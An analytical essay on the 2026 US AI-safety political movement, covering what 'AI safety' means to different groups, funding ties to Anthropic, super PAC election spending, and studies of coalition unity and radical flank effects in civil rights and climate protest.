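A movement that recruits people with different worries may also find that its members use the same words to mean different things. The AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term "conflationary alliance" in a 2023 essay on consciousness. Critch had asked people what they meant by "consciousness" and received very different answers, although they tended to agree that it was valuable. They could defend its importance together, and they had a reason to avoid defining it precisely, because any definition would leave some of them out.

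"AI safety" has at least three common meanings, and each would lead to a different test:

| What "AI safety" means | What a safety test would check |
|---|---|
| Protecting children | Whether a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm |
| Reliable products | How often the system makes mistakes |
| Preventing extinction | Whether the model could help make a biological weapon or escape human control |

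A parent, a hospital that buys software and a researcher worried about extinction could all support a law requiring companies to test AI for safety. They would discover their disagreement when officials decided which tests to require. A chatbot that is gentle with teenagers and rarely makes mistakes could still give expert help to someone who wants to start a pandemic.

The ambiguity of "safety" does little harm when groups can support the same demand whatever they mean by the word. In April 2026 the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organisations concerned with children's safety, disability rights, technology companies and AI safety asked Democratic members of Congress in a letter to reject endorsements from Leading the Future (Tech Oversight Project, *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs*, 2026). Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise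 and spend unlimited money on elections. It wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and the signatories could oppose that without agreeing on what safety meant.

The ambiguity matters more when an opponent can choose the meaning. OpenAI and Common Sense Media agreed to support a California ballot measure called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. In March 2026 the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) joined a coalition asking OpenAI to withdraw what EPIC called its "AI safety" initiative. The coalition said the measure's protections for children were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. Even a much better child safety law would leave most of the danger that extinction-focused groups worry about unaddressed, but a company that supported one could truthfully claim to support AI safety legislation.

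Ambiguity is also a poor basis for policies that require large sacrifices. Some safety advocates think only drastic measures would help much, such as an international pause or strict limits on who may own AI chips. A legislator who supports AI safety because of what chatbots do to teenagers has little reason to accept those sacrifices. These advocates therefore prefer to explain why superintelligence is dangerous, even if they have fewer allies as a result. Advocates who mainly want independent audits can tolerate more ambiguity, because audits could cover several kinds of harm.

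### Money and independence

Much of the money for AI safety comes from donors linked to effective altruism or from people who work at AI companies. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy with close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic, has funded safety groups for years (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*).

Anthropic also funds political work directly. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the company gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the network led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. The network grew out of conversations in which safety activists, Anthropic employees and donors loosely tied to effective altruism discussed how to counter Leading the Future. Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*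 (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

Opponents have used these ties to question the groups' motives. In the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) linked organisations that warn about AI to Anthropic's allies. Anthropic's critics also say that it wants regulation to hinder new competitors.

The groups' ties to Anthropic are weak evidence that it decides what they say, because a company will naturally fund people who already agree with it. A better test is whether a group that depends on Anthropic's money ever campaigns for something the company opposes. Public First's position does not provide that test, because it wants binding rules for the leading AI companies and Amodei does too. A campaign for a general pause would be more informative, though a group that wanted one would be wise to find other donors.

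Employees' donations do not always serve their employers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was one of Leading the Future's largest donors, but he cancelled a second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff objected. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI workers had sided with Anthropic in their political giving. These workers may still own shares in an AI company, but they were not following their management's instructions.

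Unions have provided some money from outside the industry. The American Federation of Teachers helped fund the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future, a political group that OpenAI's president funded. The union's training agreement with OpenAI evidently did not stop it from opposing that group.

### Election spending in 2026

The groups that wanted more regulation outspent the industry's super PACs in the 2026 elections. Gage counts $44.4 million from AI safety and progressive groups, about 61 percent of the $72.3 million that AI-focused super PACs spent. Other counts differ somewhat, depending on which groups and donors they include. In July, Axios expected the industry's influence to grow (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026), but Leading the Future ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent.

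Three main networks spent money on the pro-regulation side. Carson's Public First supported candidates from both parties. The Guardrails Alliance, which progressive organisers started in June, and Tomorrow Together, led by veterans of Democratic politics, mostly attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry. Gage's account of the general election gives these results:

| Network | What it did | Result |
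|---|---|---|
| Public First | Supported four Democrats | All four won |
| | Supported five Republicans | One won |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat | All five lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |

The three networks do not seem to have spent against each other in the races Gage lists. None of the nine candidates listed for Public First ran in a race where either of the other networks had a target. Guardrails and Tomorrow Together overlapped in only one race, where both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. The networks may have divided the races among themselves or chosen them separately.

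Their strategies still conflicted because they disagreed about the Republican Party. Public First Action announced $15 million in July to help a dozen Republican members of Congress, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Shaunna Thomas, executive director of Guardrails, thought Republican leaders were at odds with public opinion and wanted Democrats to take up the issue "boldly". Every Republican Public First helped elect would have made a Democratic majority less likely. But Public First had a good reason to want Republican allies, since Democrats would still need some Republican votes in the Senate.

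Guardrails also upset some Democrats by opposing Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, one of the members the April letter had asked to reject Leading the Future's endorsement. Some Democrats warned that attacks on members of their own party could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI. Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that Guardrails Action, a related group, threatened politicians in October with "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations.

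Public First's most expensive campaign was in a Democratic primary in New York in June, where it spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Lasher had co-sponsored the same law and supported a moratorium on building data centers. Public First had therefore spent its money helping one supporter of AI regulation against another, and Leading the Future had gained very little by defeating Bores.

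Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened, and that the backlash brought Bores close to winning. Public First's spending could also explain much of that rise.

Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute responded to the November results with a statement titled *The pro-human movement is winning*. The results are weaker evidence for this than they look. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so many of the Republicans whom Guardrails and Tomorrow Together opposed would probably have lost anyway. Public First's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, which is also what one would expect in a Democratic landslide. Gomez's defeat is harder to explain by the landslide, but it is a single case. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI had not decided most people's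 votes, but that the new Congress was much more likely to pass strong AI legislation.

The networks may find it harder to avoid interfering with each other in future elections. Guardrails says its goal is to make AI money "politically toxic". If it succeeds, candidates may also become reluctant to accept help from Public First, which relies heavily on money from Anthropic.

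## Do united coalitions win more often?

The Democratic landslide of November 2026 makes it hard to tell how much the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together achieved. Famous coalitions, such as the one behind the landmine treaty, show that a united campaign can win, but not how often united campaigns win or whether a more divided campaign would have won too. Answering those questions requires experiments or studies that compare many coalitions.

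### Why famous victories mislead

Successful campaigns leave more evidence than failed ones. A success leaves a treaty, memoirs and sometimes a Nobel Prize, while a campaign that collapses after three meetings may leave a few emails, and groups that never manage to form a coalition leave even less. Someone who studies only successful campaigns will find that they had a clear demand and people skilled at bringing groups together, but won't learn how many failed campaigns had them too.

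Groups may also be more willing to unite when they expect to win. Heaney and Leifeld, in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, argue that groups may contribute more to a coalition with members from both parties if they take this as a sign that it will succeed. Suzanne Staggenborg, whose work Van Dyke and Amos review, found that American abortion rights groups worked together to take advantage of new opportunities as well as to fight threats. Hundreds of organisations joined the landmine campaign in 1996 and 1997, when some governments were already moving towards a ban. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws only after a compromise that might have saved the proposal collapsed.

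An invented example shows how much this can distort the evidence. Suppose campaigners work on 100 bills. Fifty have a favourable political climate and an 80 percent chance of passing, while the other 50 have a 20 percent chance. Unity doesn't change any bill's chances, but groups unite on most of the favourable bills and few of the others.

| Campaigners | Favourable bills | Unfavourable bills | Expected wins | Success rate |
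|---|---|---|---|---|
| United | 40 | 10 | 32 + 2 = 34 | 68% |
| Divided | 10 | 40 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 32% |

In this example, united campaigners win more than twice as often, even though their unity had no effect. A researcher who compared bills with similar political climates would find no difference, but political climate is hard to measure. If groups instead united mainly when they were in trouble, united campaigners would win less often and unity would look harmful. Some early statistical studies of lobbying did find no link, or a negative one, between working in a coalition and winning.

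### Broad coalitions in Europe and Latin America

*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) compared 122 coalitions that lobbied on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It measured success by how far a coalition attained its policy preferences, and tested whether coalitions that combined different kinds of interests, such as business associations and NGOs, did better than more uniform ones.

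More diverse coalitions had significantly higher success on issues that received a lot of attention from lobbyists, but diversity was associated with lower success on issues that received little. Junk's explanation is that when many lobbyists are fighting over an issue, politicians worry about adopting a policy without broad support, so an alliance of unlikely partners reassures them. The partners also have more reason to settle their differences. When an issue gets little attention, politicians care less about broad support, but the partners still have to spend time reaching agreement.

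All 122 were already coalitions, so the study compares diverse alliances with uniform ones rather than united groups with divided ones. The measure of success also favours modest demands. In the earlier example of a law on AI testing, four groups could agree to ask for a strictness of 5 and get exactly that. If two of them had instead campaigned alone for 9 and got 7, they would have counted as less successful despite winning a stricter law. A diverse coalition is more likely to settle on a modest demand, which could explain some of its success on prominent issues, but not why diversity went with less success on quiet ones.

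Paul Almeida studied campaigns that succeeded or failed in stopping government policies. Almeida's 2010 study, described by Van Dyke and Amos, compared movements against free-market reforms in five Latin American countries. Almeida found that movements did better where activists formed broad coalitions. An earlier comparison of campaigns over privatisation and austerity measures in El Salvador and Costa Rica had the same result. In one of those campaigns, telecommunications unions joined with students, teachers, environmental groups, parishes and peasant federations, which according to Almeida let them "unleash a nation-wide campaign of mass disruption". Joyce Gelb and Colleen Shogan found a similar pattern in American campaigns against the privatisation of hospitals.

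These outcomes matter more than a rating on a survey, but there are few cases and the countries differ in many ways. Almeida also found that democratisation had helped the new alliances form. A government newly answerable to voters may be easier to defeat whether or not its opponents are united, so democratisation could have produced both the coalitions and some of their victories. The campaigners were also trying to stop something, which takes less agreement than writing a new law. Van Dyke and Amos concluded that research on how a coalition's form affects its success was limited.

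### Radical tactics and radical demands

A movement might also benefit from being divided, if its radicals make its moderates look reasonable. Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", examined donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. According to Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022), he found that donations rose several times over during the radical protests of the early 1960s, and that moderate organisations such as the NAACP received more of the new money than radical ones. But the protests may not have caused this, since radicals sometimes turn to drastic tactics because moderates are already winning the public's attention.

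Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) avoided this problem with two online experiments, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. The first had 1,116 American participants and concerned animal rights; the second had 1,656 and concerned climate change. Everyone read about two invented groups. The second group was moderate and always described in the same way. The first group's tactics and demands were each either moderate or radical, which made four versions.

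In the climate experiment, for example, the moderate demand was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and the radical one was to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Moderate tactics were peaceful marches and teach-ins, while radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The table shows how the first group's tactics changed people's average ratings of the moderate group.

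| Rating of the moderate group | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it, climate (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

Support for the moderates rose slightly in both experiments, by about 0.14 standard deviations each time (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). With an effect of that size, if one person who had read about radical tactics and one who had not were picked at random, the first would be more supportive about 54 percent of the time.

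The first group's radical demands, unlike its radical tactics, did not significantly change support for the moderate group in either experiment, although in the animal rights experiment people identified with the moderates slightly more after reading about a group with radical demands. The demands greatly reduced support for the radicals themselves. Support for the animal rights group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all human use of animal products, a bigger drop than the one from 3.94 to 2.99 when it used radical tactics. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public focuses more on what activists do than on what they say they want.

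The experiments probably made it easier to find a benefit. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which invites comparison, and no opponent told them that both groups were really the same. Either condition may not hold outside an experiment.

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) found a less consistent pattern. In two experiments, 485 people in Britain read a fictitious newspaper article about protests over food at a university, and 455 people in the United States read one about protests against fracking. In the British experiment, a violent group made people more willing to support a peaceful one. In the American experiment, the main effect was that the violent group lost support when it appeared beside a peaceful one. American participants who already sympathised with the protesters' cause reacted more strongly to the protesters' tactics.

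### Friends of the Earth and the motorway blockades

The British group Just Stop Oil provided a test with real organisations when it blockaded the M25, the motorway around London, from 7 to 11 November 2022. Ozden and Ostarek (2023), in *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling*, describe surveys by the polling company YouGov before and after the blockade. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people on 4 November and contacted them again from 14 to 21 November, when 1,415 replied. The researchers had predicted that people would identify more with Friends of the Earth, the moderate group in the study, and support it more.

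The results supported the prediction. In an article for the Big Issue, the head of Social Change Lab, which did the research, reports that people who knew about one of the group's protests became more inclined to support Friends of the Earth. But Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, write that surveys around real protests support the idea of a radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

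The study surveyed the same people twice, so a change in the results could not come merely from polling different people. But people were not randomly assigned to hear about the blockade. Those who noticed it may follow environmental news closely and may have come across Friends of the Earth in the same week. The UN climate summit in Egypt also opened between the two surveys, on 6 November. Brent Simpson, who led the earlier experiments, co-wrote the published study, so it is not a fully independent replication.

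Gaining support for a moderate organisation is also different from winning the policies it wants. Just Stop Oil wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. In a July 2023 survey of 250 people by Berglund and colleagues, 83 percent had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe this demand reasonably accurately. The Labour government later banned new licences in the North Sea, and Just Stop Oil claimed success when it ended its disruptive protests in 2025. The researchers think it is impossible to say whether any party would have taken a different position without the campaign. They also found that the previous government had cited the protests to justify stricter protest laws, which also applied to other climate groups.

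### Larger and newer studies

The largest experiment among these studies contradicts Simpson and colleagues. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* (Fuller and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. It compared a control group with participants who learned about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the reductions were larger for more extreme protests. The study found no sign that extreme protests helped a more moderate group.

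The experiment was probably large enough to detect a benefit. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each of the five groups had about 1,600 people, enough to clearly show an effect as large as the American one. The French may react differently to protest, or the effect may depend on exactly what people read.

Results from other experiments differ on the harm to climate policy. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 people in Britain, in which extreme tactics turned people against the activists but not against the wider movement. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a British trial that compared 2,573 people who had each read one of 100 real news articles with 649 who had read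 none. Support for three environmental policies was up by 3 percent from a baseline of 47 percent, while the share of people who saw themselves as environmentalists was down by 5 percent from a baseline of 54 percent. Using real articles makes this trial more realistic than one with invented groups, but it did not measure support for a moderate organisation.

The effect may also fade. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They compared how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, and coverage of Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorised demonstrations, affected attitudes to Fridays for Future.

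Over 30 days, coverage of the radicals (Last Generation) was associated with relatively more favourable news coverage of the moderates (Fridays for Future). Much of this difference arose because repeated coverage of Fridays for Future made later articles less favourable to it, not because coverage of Last Generation made them more favourable. Comments on a left-leaning newspaper's website also became more supportive, while those on a right-leaning one became less so. These patterns did not last, and in the long run coverage of Last Generation seems to have slowed the growth of support among left-leaning commenters. The study is observational, and people who comment on news articles are not typical readers, but it suggests that a survey taken ten days after a blockade may capture a temporary reaction.

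### What the studies measure

| Evidence | What it measures | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Junk | Whether policy matched a coalition's preferences | More and less diverse coalitions |
| Almeida | Whether movements defeated reforms | Broader and narrower alliances |
| Simpson and colleagues | Public support for a moderate group | Radical and moderate behaviour by another group |
| Ozden and Ostarek | The same, for a real organisation | The same people before and after a protest |

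None of this work isolates the effect of unity. Junk and Almeida come closest to measuring victory, but they could not control which groups joined forces or when. In the radical flank experiments, researchers controlled what people read, but the results give no information about whether the groups were coordinating. The public would see a radical group and a moderate one whether the two had privately agreed that one would lobby while the other blocked a road, or detested each other. A positive radical flank effect is therefore a reason for groups to keep separate identities, but not to quarrel.

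Lobbyists tend to think well of coalitions, but their opinions do not settle whether coalitions help, because they choose which ones to join and may credit a coalition with a victory that would have happened without it. Hadden's study of climate groups uses statistics to explain how protest spread between organisations, but its claim that division reduced their influence rests mainly on one summit.

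Studies of whole campaigns also disagree about the effect of radicals. Of those Dasch and colleagues review, two found that campaigns with a radical flank made more progress, while Chenoweth and Schock found no significant effect. Support for the anti-austerity movement fell after an unexpected riot in Barcelona.

To measure the effect of unity directly, a researcher would have to randomly assign similar campaigns to unite or stay apart, then see which laws passed. Few organisations would agree to that. A smaller experiment might be possible, in which the same groups send the same demand to some legislators' offices in one joint letter and to others in separate letters. This would measure only the offices' replies, but it would vary unity while keeping the demand the same.

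### What could carry over to AI

Junk's finding about prominent issues probably applies to the American fight over preemption, which has attracted heavy lobbying. A coalition of unions, parents' groups, conservatives and safety researchers should be more persuasive there than safety researchers alone. If Junk's finding about quiet issues also applies, a few specialists might do better alone on something like the detailed rules for licensing AI auditors. Junk studied European countries, though, and an American bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate may depend even more on support from both parties.

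Almeida's result is harder to apply to AI safety because the Latin American coalitions could disrupt public services, and most AI safety groups have no comparable power. The building trades could hold up data centers, but they want to build them. Van Dyke and Amos describe a coalition that applied pressure through contracts. When workers at a Mexican factory that made clothes for Nike went on strike, the AFL-CIO put them in touch with American students, who threatened their universities' contracts with Nike. Nike then pressed the factory to improve conditions.

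AI companies may be open to similar pressure because a handful of them compete for the same customers and staff. OpenAI's employees have already had some influence on the company president's political donations. But a rich company can afford to lose some customers, and those customers may move to a competitor that is no safer.

The companies are also divided in ways that these studies do not cover. Anthropic and OpenAI's president funded opposite sides in the 2026 elections. If regulation passes, the split among the companies may have contributed more than civil society's unity. A study that counted only the campaigners' alliances would miss this, and would also miss cases where companies settle their differences and defeat a united coalition.

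The radical flank experiments give little reason to expect that a call to ban superintelligence will make groups that want audits more popular. Moderate groups benefited from other groups' radical tactics, rather than from radical demands such as a ban. However, the participants were rating organisations, not choosing between bills. A senator who has to vote may still find audits an attractive compromise if the alternative is a ban.

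Radical tactics are a risky way to get the same benefit. Opponents will try to convince the public that moderates and radicals belong together, as a British minister did when he called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Shared donors, which Leicht worried about, would make the link hard to deny. The German results suggest that the damage could be worst among conservatives, whose votes any federal AI law still needs. Simpson and colleagues found no such difference between Republicans and Democrats, but nobody in their experiments told Republicans that the moderates and radicals were the same.
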